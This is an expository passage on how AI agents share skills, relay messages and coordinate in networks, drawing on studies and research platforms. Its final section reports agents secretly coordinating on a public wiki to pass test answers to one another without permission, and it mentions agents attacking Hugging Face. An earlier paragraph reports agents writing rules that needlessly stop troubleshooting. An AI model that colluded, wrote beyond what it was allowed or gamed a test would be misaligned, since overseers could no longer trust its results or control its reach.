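These agents needed long training to learn how to imitate. Language-model agents, which came into wide use soon afterwards, can adopt a strategy as soon as they read it. The text enters the model's context, the material it processes before producing its next output, and changes the agent's behaviour without changing the weights. The agent loses the strategy once the text leaves the context, unless it has saved the strategy in notes or in a skill library, a collection of skill files it can search and load. If the strategy is code, the agent can run it without working out why it works.

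Copying a file is also easier to undo than copying weights. In population-based training, a network that copies another loses its own weights. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, an agent added the copied skill file to its library and could go back to any of its older files. When agents could see their peers' files, those running GLM averaged 1.3 percentage points higher accuracy over the course of learning, and those running GPT-OSS used a third fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) to learn.

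Researchers have applied the methods for sharing weights and experience to text. In *AgentPSO* (2026), agents rewrite their skills after reading peers' attempts and also move towards the best skill in the group. Finding that skill requires access to every agent's results, as ranking does in population-based training. The agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) pool records of their work, and each then changes its own code. *SkillClaw* (2026) uses a central coordinator to collect records from many users' agents, update the skills and send the new versions to every agent.

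#### Do skills work for other agents?

A skill written by one model usually helps another, but often less than a skill made for that second model. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports tests in which three models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-4B and Claude Opus 4.6, each used skill libraries developed for the others. In all 18 transfers, the model did better than it did with no skills, by between 2.85 and 50 percentage points, but never better than it did with the library developed for it.

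Weaker models often gain the most. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), six models used the same skill library, built from GPT-4o's work, and none did worse with it than without it. Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5% of a set of simulated household tasks with the library, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o. But the strongest models don't always write the most useful skills. *SkillGen* (2026) compared 120 pairings in which one model wrote skills and a different model used them. Qwen-2.5-7B, an old and small model, was the best writer on average for the household tasks.

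Transfers can also do harm. In the *SkillGen* comparison, 42% of the pairings improved results by more than five points, but 30% made them worse. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 to four weaker models. Skills from two of the three writing methods transferred reasonably well. Those from the third, AutoSkill, led to worse results than having no skills, apparently because they were too closely tied to the model that wrote them. So an agent can't assume a skill will work for it just because a more capable agent uses it.

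*SkillBuffBench* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark of 87 tasks in which curated skills raised scores by 16.6 points on average but lowered them on 13 tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves were not an adequate substitute for curated ones. Such tests also make adoption look easier than it is, because they supply suitable skills, while a working agent has to find the right one in a library where most don't apply. Reading a skill and carrying out its steps also uses tokens. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) cites a test in which skills increased token use by up to 451% in some cases.

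A bad skill does more damage than a bad answer because agents keep reusing it. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) examined the notes that agents wrote after failing at tasks. One agent wrote a rule to stop troubleshooting and hand over the problem after three unsuccessful explanations, even when repairs were still possible. On the household tasks, the rate of such harmful instructions was 35.5% in the memories that Qwen3.5-27B saved and 37.0% in its skills. Stronger models generally made fewer of these errors. A peer that copies such a rule without the record of the failure can't see how little evidence supports it.

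#### Drift along a chain

Agents often rewrite a message before forwarding it, and small changes can add up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using six models with up to 70 billion parameters where the size was disclosed. In each chain, a single model processed a text written by a person and then its own successive outputs, for 50 steps in total. Depending on the chain, the model was told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The team ran five chains for each combination of model, instruction and one of 20 starting texts.

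Many texts drifted towards the same end point, which the researchers call an attractor. They estimated it by fitting a straight line to each property:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, the attractor lies at I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. For text length, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.6, the attractor is 400/(1 − 0.6) = 1,000 characters. A text of 500 characters grows to 700 after 50 steps and 820 after 100, while one of 2,000 shrinks to 1,600 and then 1,360.

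Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. Texts changed least when models rephrased them and most when models continued them. Rude or hostile language disappeared fastest, whichever model was rewriting the text. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Comparing models after a single step could be misleading. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) extended such chains to 100 steps and had people read the results. It concludes that readers may not notice what has been filtered out, and may even prefer the filtered text.

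Current models can relay facts far more reliably when they only have to restate them. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed messages containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, through six steps. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%. The small model did best with ordinary prose and an instruction to keep every name and number exactly. With JSON, a structured format with fixed labels, it lost 20% of the facts in the first step but only about 5 percentage points more over the next five. In an earlier study of agents delegating work, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% in five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, because those agents had to transform the information at each stage instead of just restating it.

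Agents that relay messages faithfully also pass on the errors in them. Midway through some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with a wrong one. The wrong name survived three more steps in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Later agents could not have corrected it from the text alone, because nothing else in the message showed who was really responsible. An agent that receives a claim about batches of 64, however, can check it by running the program.

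## How the network's shape trades speed against variety

An agent can run the program to confirm that batches of 64 are faster than its current setting, but this test can't show that they are the fastest available. If every agent adopts them and then tries only small changes, the group may never test a very different setting that works much better. The chance that it will depends partly on how fast the news about batches of 64 spreads, and therefore on which agents exchange messages.

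### A problem with two peaks

Researchers often picture a search problem as a landscape, in which each possible solution is a location and its score is the height. A smooth landscape has one peak, and an agent that keeps stepping uphill reaches it from anywhere. A rugged landscape has several peaks of different heights, so a series of small improvements can lead to a dead end. Suppose the image program has these scores, where higher is faster:

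| Batch size | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The lower peak is at a batch size of 64 and the higher one at 2,048. An agent at 64 that only halves or doubles its batch size finds nothing better. It would have to go through 128, 256 and 512, which all score below 1.5, before it reached 1,024.

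Agent A starts with a batch size of 32, agents B, C and D with 8, and agent E with 256. In each round, every agent copies the batch size of its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scores higher than it does. If no neighbour scores higher, the agent tries half and double its own batch size and keeps any improvement.

If all five agents can see one another, B, C, D and E copy A's 32 in the first round, while A moves up to 64. In the second round the others copy 64, and no agent moves again. E started on the slope of the higher peak, but its score was only 1.1, so it copied A instead of climbing. This is premature convergence, which was also a problem for the small populations in population-based training.

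Now suppose the agents stand in a line, from A to E, and each sees only the agents next to it:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Average score, line | Average score, all connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 32 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 256 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 256 | 512 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
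| 4 | 64 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1.74 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

E's only neighbour has a lower score, so E keeps climbing and reaches the higher peak in round 3. The new setting then travels back along the line and reaches A in round 7. The fully connected group leads for two rounds, then stays behind.

The line gives E time to climb but doesn't guarantee success. If E had been between A and B, it would have copied A in the first round, and the whole line would have ended up at 64.

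### Simulations and people disagree

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in a fully connected network and in one where agents saw only those nearby. The second network was less efficient, which in network research means that information needs more steps to cross it, but its agents found better solutions in the long run.

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports the opposite result for people searching a hidden map for the location with the highest payoff. Groups in efficient networks earned more, even on rugged maps. The study ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Each person had 15 rounds and could see where three neighbours had searched and what they had earned. The eight networks tested differed only in how the links were arranged, and the average distance between two people ranged from 2.20 steps in the most efficient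 network to 3.87 in the least efficient.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of these games. Average payoffs fell by 4.65 points for each additional step of average distance, or by about 8 points between the networks with the shortest and longest average distances. But there were only eight networks, and when the paper averaged the games within each one, a slope this large had about an 8% chance of arising by luck, above the usual 5% cutoff.

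Other people have done better in inefficient networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data-science competition in which groups with inefficient networks beat those with efficient ones in every trial, both on the group's best solution and on its average member's solution. The disagreement therefore isn't simply between people and simulated agents.

### How the copying rule reverses the result

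Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that either kind of network can perform better on the same problem, depending on how agents copy. They simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds in ten networks, including the eight from Mason and Watts, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each solution was a string of 15 digits. On the smooth landscape, each digit contributed to the score independently. On the rugged one, each digit's contribution also depended on seven other digits, so changing one digit could lower the value of others.

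In each round, an agent looked at three others. Under copy-the-best, it considered the highest-scoring solution among them, and under the conformist rule, the most common one. The agent switched only if that solution scored higher than its own. Otherwise it changed a single digit of its own solution and kept the change if the score rose. This conformist rule is therefore safer than the one described earlier, under which agents follow the majority regardless of quality.

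On the rugged landscape, inefficient networks ended with better solutions when agents copied the best, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but efficient networks did better when agents used the conformist rule. An agent that copies the best of three solutions will often find one better than its own, so it copies a lot and explores little. An inefficient network makes up for this by delaying the copying. The most common of three solutions is less often an improvement, so conformist agents explore more and benefit from an efficient network that quickly spreads what they find.

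The conformist rule also finished ahead of copy-the-best in every network, although copy-the-best led early on. Sampling three agents worked better than sampling nine, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain an improvement, so more agents keep exploring. On the smooth landscape, every rule eventually reached the peak, and copy-the-best got there fastest.

This could explain the results of Mason and Watts if their participants copied in a roughly conformist way. Barkoczi and Galesic got the same reversal on a landscape like the one in that experiment, but they didn't know which rule the participants had used. Mason and Watts offered the related explanation that people copied one another only partly and inaccurately, and so kept enough variety for fast communication to be useful.

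Agents can also work on a solution together instead of copying a finished one. In the *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) model, partners with different skills can find solutions that neither would reach alone. Inefficient networks do better when agents mostly copy, and highly connected ones do better when agents mostly collaborate. A well-connected group can get the benefits of both if its members collaborate first and copy later.

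### Language-model agents on the same eight networks

He and colleagues also gave the map task to groups of 16 language-model agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. The groups played 480 games with each version of the instructions, using the eight original networks and 60 new maps.

With the standard instructions, the shape of the network made no clear difference. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, an agent's first choice was the exact centre of the map. The 16 agents therefore saw the payoff of only one location in the first round and could learn nothing new from their neighbours.

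He and colleagues then added one sentence telling agents to make their first choice at random, and average payoffs rose by 9.44 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Efficient networks now had an advantage too, but the two extremes differed by only about 2.3 points. The advantage came from the early rounds and had disappeared by the last one, when almost all agents in a group were searching the same small area.

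The agents lost variety faster than people did. After the first round, agents with random starts chose a location close to a neighbour's previous one 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. By round 15, agents in the same group were on average 2 to 3 grid units apart, while people were 10 apart. The agents also copied less selectively. Among people, those who copied more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.42 for agents with random starts and 0.25 for those with the standard instructions.

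Inefficient networks showed no sign of doing better on the more rugged maps. However, any agent could jump to any location, and 15 rounds may be too few for a slow network to catch up. The experiment also used only one model and one set of instructions, and agents running a stronger model might spread out without being told to.

### When a group stops collecting evidence

Fast communication can also cause trouble in problems without peaks, if the group has to learn from noisy results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who choose between an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment is well understood, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on whichever treatment they think is better.

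The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who test it each get a slightly discouraging result. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. One such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and two multiply them by 4/9. If everyone hears both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment drops from 66% to 46%. All four then use the old treatment, so no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake. The probability that both results are discouraging is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

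If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to about 56%, and she would have kept testing the better treatment for at least one more round. The sticky sets in the bandit algorithm likewise keep each option in use, by requiring some agent to test it however discouraging the results are.

Zollman simulated larger groups 10,000 times for each network. Groups in which everyone saw every result were less likely to settle on the better treatment than groups arranged in a ring, but they reached it much sooner when they did. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the six-researcher networks, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and sparser networks generally did better. Four of the five most reliable networks would have split in two if they had lost any one link.

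Unlucky results influenced more researchers in dense networks. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatments in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely to abandon it by the next round. When the old treatment was better, every network reached the right answer, so dense communication saved time without making errors more likely.

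*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the advantage of fewer links does not hold when the model's parameters change. Zollman's result is therefore a warning about what can happen, but a poor basis for removing links from a real network. In a later review, Zollman (2025) concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe, because much depends on the learning problem.

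### Discoveries that build on one another

Variety is especially useful when new solutions combine old ones. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), people mixed three ingredients at a time to make remedies for a virus. Certain mixtures unlocked new ingredients that made better remedies possible. There were two paths with three discoveries each, and a player needed the third discovery from both to go further.

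According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the experiment involved 144 students in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts. In fully connected groups, everyone saw all the remedies the other five made. Partly connected groups were split into three pairs. Players saw only their partner's remedies, except when someone occasionally visited another pair in the second half.

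| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third discovery on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third discovery on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Fully connected groups did better at first. But players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70% of the time, so the whole group soon followed one path. Starting again on the other path then meant accepting much lower scores. On average, these groups stopped improving their remedies after 35 attempts. Every partly connected group that completed both paths went on to combine them.

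Separation didn't always produce variety. Of the five partly connected groups that failed, three failed because all their pairs happened to choose the same path. If pairs chose at random, they would all match a quarter of the time with three pairs and about 6% of the time with five. In the other two groups, pairs began on different paths, but the visits brought everyone onto one path before both paths were complete.

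Derex and Boyd attribute the difference between their results and Mason and Watts's to the type of problem. On Mason and Watts's map, a person stuck on a low peak could reach the highest one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy task, players had to unlock ingredients before they could make the best mixtures, so one guess was never enough. Many strategies for AI agents probably also depend on earlier work, such as code that needs a library another agent has written.

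Copying was effortless in this experiment, so isolated pairs never lost a discovery. Outside the laboratory, small groups may lose skills when members leave or copy badly. Derex and Boyd therefore expect the best level of contact to be between isolation and full connection.

### Networks that change over time

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) tested similar arrangements on artificial learners. Its system, SAPIENS, has ten agents that each train by reinforcement learning in their own copy of a game. Each agent keeps a store of its past moves and rewards. From time to time, it copies a random sample of them into its neighbours' stores, and the neighbours then train on what they receive.

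In the game, agents combine elements to make new ones. The easiest version has a single path of discoveries. In another, based on Derex and Boyd's task, two paths each lead to a dead end, but combining an element from each opens a third path with higher rewards. The last version has ten separate paths, only one of which leads to the highest reward.

The researchers compared a fully connected network, a ring, a small-world network (mostly local links plus a few long ones), and a changing network in which agents worked in pairs and sometimes visited another pair for a while.

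In the version with merging paths, at least one agent found the best solution in 65% of trials with the changing network, 30% with the small-world network and 20% with the ring. The fully connected agents never found it. Two standard designs in which ten workers feed a single central learner found it in 0% and 5% of trials. The changing network was clearly better than full connection and the ring, but its lead over agents that shared nothing was not statistically reliable. With ten paths, its lead over every alternative was statistically reliable.

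With a single path, all the networks succeeded, but the fully connected one was the slowest. Each of its agents had the most varied experience, but their experiences were so similar that the group as a whole had the least variety. Its agents also changed their behaviour most often, and Nisioti and colleagues suspect that this instability cancelled out the benefit of having more experience.

With ten paths, sharing made groups' experience more varied instead of more uniform, probably because agents that heard about one path could explore further along it. Larger groups did better when sparsely connected and worse when fully connected. The tests covered only these games and a simple navigation task, so the same pattern may not hold for agents that write code or do research.

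### Programs that choose what to share

All these networks determine who hears from whom, but not what each message contains. Colas and colleagues leave both open in their program search. Their simulated players play a game based on *Little Alchemy 2*. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and can discover up to 720 elements by combining two at a time. Water and fire, for example, make steam.

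Ten agents play for 150 steps and try one combination per step. The group's score is the number of different elements its members have found. After each step, agents can receive up to 20 memories of combinations that others have tried. A memory lets the recipient use the elements in it for one step only. To keep an element, the agent has to make it itself, so sharing can't increase the score unless it leads somebody to a new discovery.

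The researchers started with five ways of sharing, all of which pick memories at random:

- Agents share nothing.
- Agents exchange memories within fixed pairs.
- Agents work in pairs but sometimes visit others, as in SAPIENS.
- Agents share along a random network in which each possible link exists with probability 20%.
- Each agent receives 20 random memories from the rest of the group at every step.

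A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then wrote new sharing programs, one at each of 200 iterations. Colas and colleagues scored each program by its average result over 30 simulations. After the first 50 iterations, the model mostly revised earlier programs or wrote alternatives to them, and better programs were more likely to serve as starting points. They ran the whole search five times.

The five starting methods found between 66 and 70 elements. The best program from each search beat the best starting method by 33% on average. One program beat it by 37%, finding about 97 elements. Its lead was almost as large in simulations of 300 steps, twice as long as those used in the search. None of the additional network designs, including a ring, a small-world network and alternating periods of isolation and sharing, performed nearly as well.

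When the researchers kept each program's timing and links but sent random memories, the average score of 100 of the best programs fell from 88 to 67, about the score with no sharing. The average for 100 of the worst programs barely changed. The number of new memories that agents received was unrelated to the score.

The best programs prioritised elements that few agents had, or that had proved useful as ingredients. Several picked discoveries for which the recipient already had one ingredient. Three divided the agents into specialised groups, and some of these three programs shared mainly within groups at first and more between them later, much like the visits in Derex and Boyd's experiment. In a separate set of about 1,000 programs, sharing recent discoveries was the strategy most closely linked to high scores. One of the best programs also warned agents about failed combinations they could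 repeat, but programs that targeted such failures generally did worse.

The programs also worked in conditions they had not evolved for. Their advantage was 17% with six agents and 49% with twenty, so an overview may help more in larger groups. When the agents were language models, the advantage was 16%.

These programs see the whole group, so their gain of about a third is also an estimate of what a network of peers may lose without that view. The estimate is probably too high, because the networks in the comparison sent random memories, while real peers can choose what to send. An agent can identify its own recent discoveries and check which ingredients a neighbour has. Only an element's rarity depends on the whole group, and agents could estimate it by gossip, just as they can count experiments. Colas and colleagues have not yet tested whether programs that see only part of the group can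 do as well.

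## Networks of AI agents that share research findings

The players in those simulations combined elements in a game with fixed rules. In 2026, networks of agents began to share findings about real research problems. Much of this work builds on autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Autoresearch gives one agent a script that trains a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Then it tries another change, with instructions never to stop. The model's score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better. The unmodified script scores 0.998.

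Karpathy built the loop for a single agent. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that it next had to become "asynchronously massively collaborative for agents". Hyperspace runs the loop on volunteers' computers and connects them peer to peer. EinsteinArena is a public website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. AutoScientists is a small team of agents that organises itself around a shared record.

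| | Hyperspace | EinsteinArena | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes experiments | Each agent, after reading peers' results | Each agent | Analyst agents, which queue them for other agents to run |
| How results travel | Gossip and replicated leaderboards | A website with solutions, scores and a forum | A log of every experiment and a forum |
| Who checks them | Other agents, which grade written papers | A public scoring program | The agent that ran the experiment, with a second run for small gains |
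| What makes an agent adopt one | Its own judgement of peers' results | Its own judgement of public solutions | A rule that makes the best program everyone's starting point |
| What is centralised | The software, six entry nodes and an archive | The server, problems, scoring and moderation | The launch, the schedule and the shared record |

### Hyperspace's first night

VentureBeat reported that 35 Hyperspace agents ran 333 experiments without supervision on the night of 8–9 March 2026. The agents were training small language models on astrophysics papers. One agent found that a technique called Kaiming initialization reduced its model's loss (prediction error) by 21%, and the idea spread through the network. These figures come from Hyperspace's own code repository, *AGI* (2026), where the company also reports that 23 other agents adopted the technique within hours.

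Kaiming initialization sets a neural network's random starting weights. Weights that are too large make signals grow at every layer, while weights that are too small make them fade. The method uses a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each unit, which gives 0.0625 for a unit with 512 inputs. Kaiming He and colleagues published it in 2015, and it has long been a standard option in machine-learning software. The episode therefore shows at most how a known technique spread among agents that weren't yet using it.

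Even the number of adopters is uncertain. Hyperspace also lists how many times agents tried each kind of change that night, and the count for Kaiming initialization is 23. The "23 others" may therefore be 23 experiments rather than 23 agents that kept the technique. The release notes describe some of the possible changes as features of the software, so several agents may have tried Kaiming initialization without hearing about it from a peer.

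The leaderboard has similar problems. Its top agent has 564 runs, more than the 333 reported for all agents combined, so the table probably covers a different period from that total. That agent used a powerful GPU and has a loss of 0.9966, while the runner-up used an ordinary processor and has a loss of 2.5086. The two losses may not be on the same scale. According to the release notes, GPU machines ran Karpathy's code, which starts at 0.998 on its original data, and other machines could fall back on a different training program.

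Hyperspace also has agents write papers about their experiments and grade one another's papers from 1 to 10. The network flags papers that score 8 or higher as breakthroughs and offers them to agents as inspiration. Agents don't have to repeat an experiment to grade the paper about it, so a result due to chance can still get a high grade. The network does check that machines perform the computing they are paid for, but it uses calculations unrelated to the experiments. Hyperspace's hourly data files carry the warning "No statistical significance testing."

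By April 2026, the company counted 660 agents and 27,247 experiments. Its repository includes no comparison with the same number of unconnected agents, so nobody can tell how much of the progress came from gossip rather than from running thousands of experiments.

### EinsteinArena's mathematical records

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes EinsteinArena, which opened on 19 March 2026. For each problem, an agent can download the scoring program, the best solutions so far and the forum discussion. It can start from the leading solution and improve it, but it has to beat the leader by a minimum margin to take first place, so a trivial change is not enough.

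By May 2026, agents had beaten the listed records for 11 of 15 problems. Some gains were tiny. The score for packing 21 circles into a rectangle rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. The score for a problem related to the prime number theorem rose much more, from 0.921 to 0.995. But that listed record belonged to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. Bianchi and colleagues mention that people already had substantially better solutions.

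The best evidence that agents built on one another's work comes from their attempts at the kissing number problem, which asks for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, because six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 spheres, and the agents tried to fit 594. The scoring program added up the overlaps, so a valid arrangement would score zero.

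The agent Gradient found an arrangement of spheres that scored 0.156, and several agents, including CHRONOS, refined it. Then alpha_omega_agents found a very different one that scored 0.0119. KawaiiCorgi started from this public solution and replaced the scoring formula with a smoother one that was easier to minimise, which reduced the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. KawaiiCorgi found that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact arrangement of 594 spheres.

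This exchange accounts for only one of the 11 spheres that EinsteinArena added to the record. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result to 604 spheres. Those agents found that the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared 496 positions. They kept these and added 108 in a new pattern. The later work also depended on an earlier agent's finding, KawaiiCorgi's rounding method, but the researchers initiated the work.

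Bianchi and colleagues also drew family trees of the submissions. They described each kissing-number solution with 140 measurements and treated the most similar earlier solution as its parent if the similarity passed a cutoff. They chose the cutoff by hand for pairs of solutions from different agents. Solutions from two agents that independently approached the same arrangement would also look like parent and child, so the trees are weaker evidence of copying than KawaiiCorgi's use of a named agent's solution.

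The EinsteinArena experiment had no control group of agents working without the forum or one another's solutions. SimpleTES, a separate system, later beat EinsteinArena's result on one of the 11 problems, so sharing on a public platform isn't the only way to set such records.

EinsteinArena also depends on people to maintain the scoring. The original scoring program for the kissing-number problem used ordinary computer arithmetic, which was too imprecise to distinguish a valid arrangement from one with minute overlaps. The team rewrote it to calculate with 80 digits. On a network without a server, every agent that had downloaded the old program would have had to learn about the fix and install it.

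### AutoScientists and autoresearch

AutoScientists normally has three analyst agents and six that run experiments. The agents discuss research directions on the forum, vote on when to end the discussion, and then divide into teams. The participating analyst whose name comes last alphabetically records the teams, so no agent is permanently in charge. If progress stalls, the agents reopen the discussion and can form new teams. They also share lists of dead ends and a single best program, the champion, which every agent uses as the basis for its next experiment. The system re-runs experiments that show small gains, because a false improvement would distort all later comparisons.

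*AutoScientists* compares this team with a single autoresearch agent on Karpathy's original task. The team reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while autoresearch took 65. Both then started from the team's best program, which scored 0.9777, with the same list of dead ends. The team lowered the score to 0.9730 with seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments, while autoresearch found no improvements in 100. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting program's score to allow for noise, and the other six changed the program. Autoresearch never tried the first of those six, which changed the order of two operations.

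The evidence for a faster start is weaker than the evidence from the second test. After 50 experiments, the team had reached 0.9777 and autoresearch 0.9790. That gap of 0.0013 is only slightly larger than the typical difference of about 0.001 between two runs of the same program. Longer runs ended at nearly the same value, 0.9777 for the team and 0.9773 for autoresearch. Three independent runs of the team finished at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, and the second had still not reached 0.978 after 64 experiments. Both systems ran the same number of experiments in the comparison, but the team used more tokens to discuss and plan them.

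The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time on four tasks to find out which ones mattered. In one version, agents kept the shared record but could not discuss results or comment on proposals. In another, six agents worked in isolation, and the best individual score counted as the group's score.

| Task | Isolated agents | Shared record, no discussion | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
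| Predicting whether drugs block a heart channel | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

In the language-model task, the six isolated agents split 50 experiments, about eight each. Five of the six made the same first improvement within their first two experiments, by halving the amount of text processed in each training step. They then went in different directions and could not combine what they found. A single autoresearch agent with all 50 experiments did better than any of them.

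The full system came first on all four tasks, but sharing does not explain every difference. The isolated version also lacked the three analysts, and removing only the analysts worsened the language-model score to 0.9817. Agents that shared everything but had to stay in teams chosen by the researchers scored 0.9833, no better than isolated agents. On the heart-channel task, the full system averaged 0.853 over three runs, the same as the isolated agents' score. Each reduced version ran only once per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The strongest evidence that a shared record helps comes from the cell-communication task, where the score more than doubled.

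More agents didn't reliably help either. In the language-model task, a team of two matched the team of nine at 0.9777, while a team of 14 reached only 0.9821.

### Sharing compared with extra compute

A network can do well because its agents learn from one another or because it makes more attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including GPU programming and formal proofs. Some agents worked alone, and others in teams of ten with a shared forum but no manager or assigned roles.

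On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten isolated agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten that shared a forum scored 79.0. The extra attempts therefore added 17 points, and sharing added about 10 more. Doubling a lone agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Teams of ten beat the best of ten isolated agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. Adding a manager to assign the work made teams worse.

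In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one agent and four isolated agents the same total budget. On Karpathy's task, both arrangements averaged 0.980, so working in parallel brought no gain. On the three other tasks, four isolated agents did better than one. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a similar limit for a different research agent, which reached the same final performance with eight GPUs and no sharing as with one GPU.

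In the first stage of Tan and colleagues' experiments, agents that could see one another's programs outperformed isolated agents by 13% on one optimisation problem but did slightly worse on a programming contest. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), four agents that shared their experience while writing GPU code produced faster programs than isolated agents in five of seven comparisons. When the agents also had different research roles, they produced the fastest program in all seven.

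Agents that share can also stop making progress. In the programming contest, Tan and colleagues took a team of four that had stalled and gave each agent 30 more attempts. The team improved by 1.4% if the agents kept their histories, and by an average of 9.2% if they discarded everything except the best program. Discarding the histories also cost less, about $15 instead of $25. The gains varied widely over the three repetitions, but agents with long histories generally made smaller and smaller edits. Passing on only the best program seems to be more useful than also keeping every failed attempt, at least once a team has stalled.

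Sharing often produces better results than isolated attempts on the same budget, but the benefit depends on the task, how the agents organise their work and how large the team is. In all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested very large teams, one team of 100 scored lower than one team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%, probably because separate teams pursued different ideas. A network of 660 agents like Hyperspace's might therefore find more if it were split into small groups that rarely exchanged results. Hyperspace could test this by running both arrangements on the same problem.

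## When agents copy what is visible rather than what works

Agents on EinsteinArena could see a score next to each solution, so they had a reason to prefer one over another. Much of what agents copy from one another has no score, such as file names, the wording of messages or the page where a group keeps its notes. The most detailed evidence about this kind of copying comes from the small public wiki that agents used during a timed test in 2026. De Marzo and colleagues found that the agents adopted pages, usernames and words roughly in proportion to each one's share of what they could see.

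### The test and the wiki

Four researchers made the episode public on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). The researchers think these agents were probably separate from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July.

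Each agent had to answer about five questions by looking up numbers on public statistics websites. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited about 43 minutes, and then had very little time for the next. Other agents were taking the same test slightly ahead or behind, so an agent on its fourth question could post the earlier questions and answers for agents still on their second. Nobody had asked the agents to help one another, and their developers had not meant them to write to the internet.

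The agents remembered nothing after a test ended, and the median time between a username's first and last edit was two hours. The pages lasted a median of about 15 days before the wiki's volunteer moderator deleted them. Anything that passed from one group of agents to the next therefore had to go through the pages.

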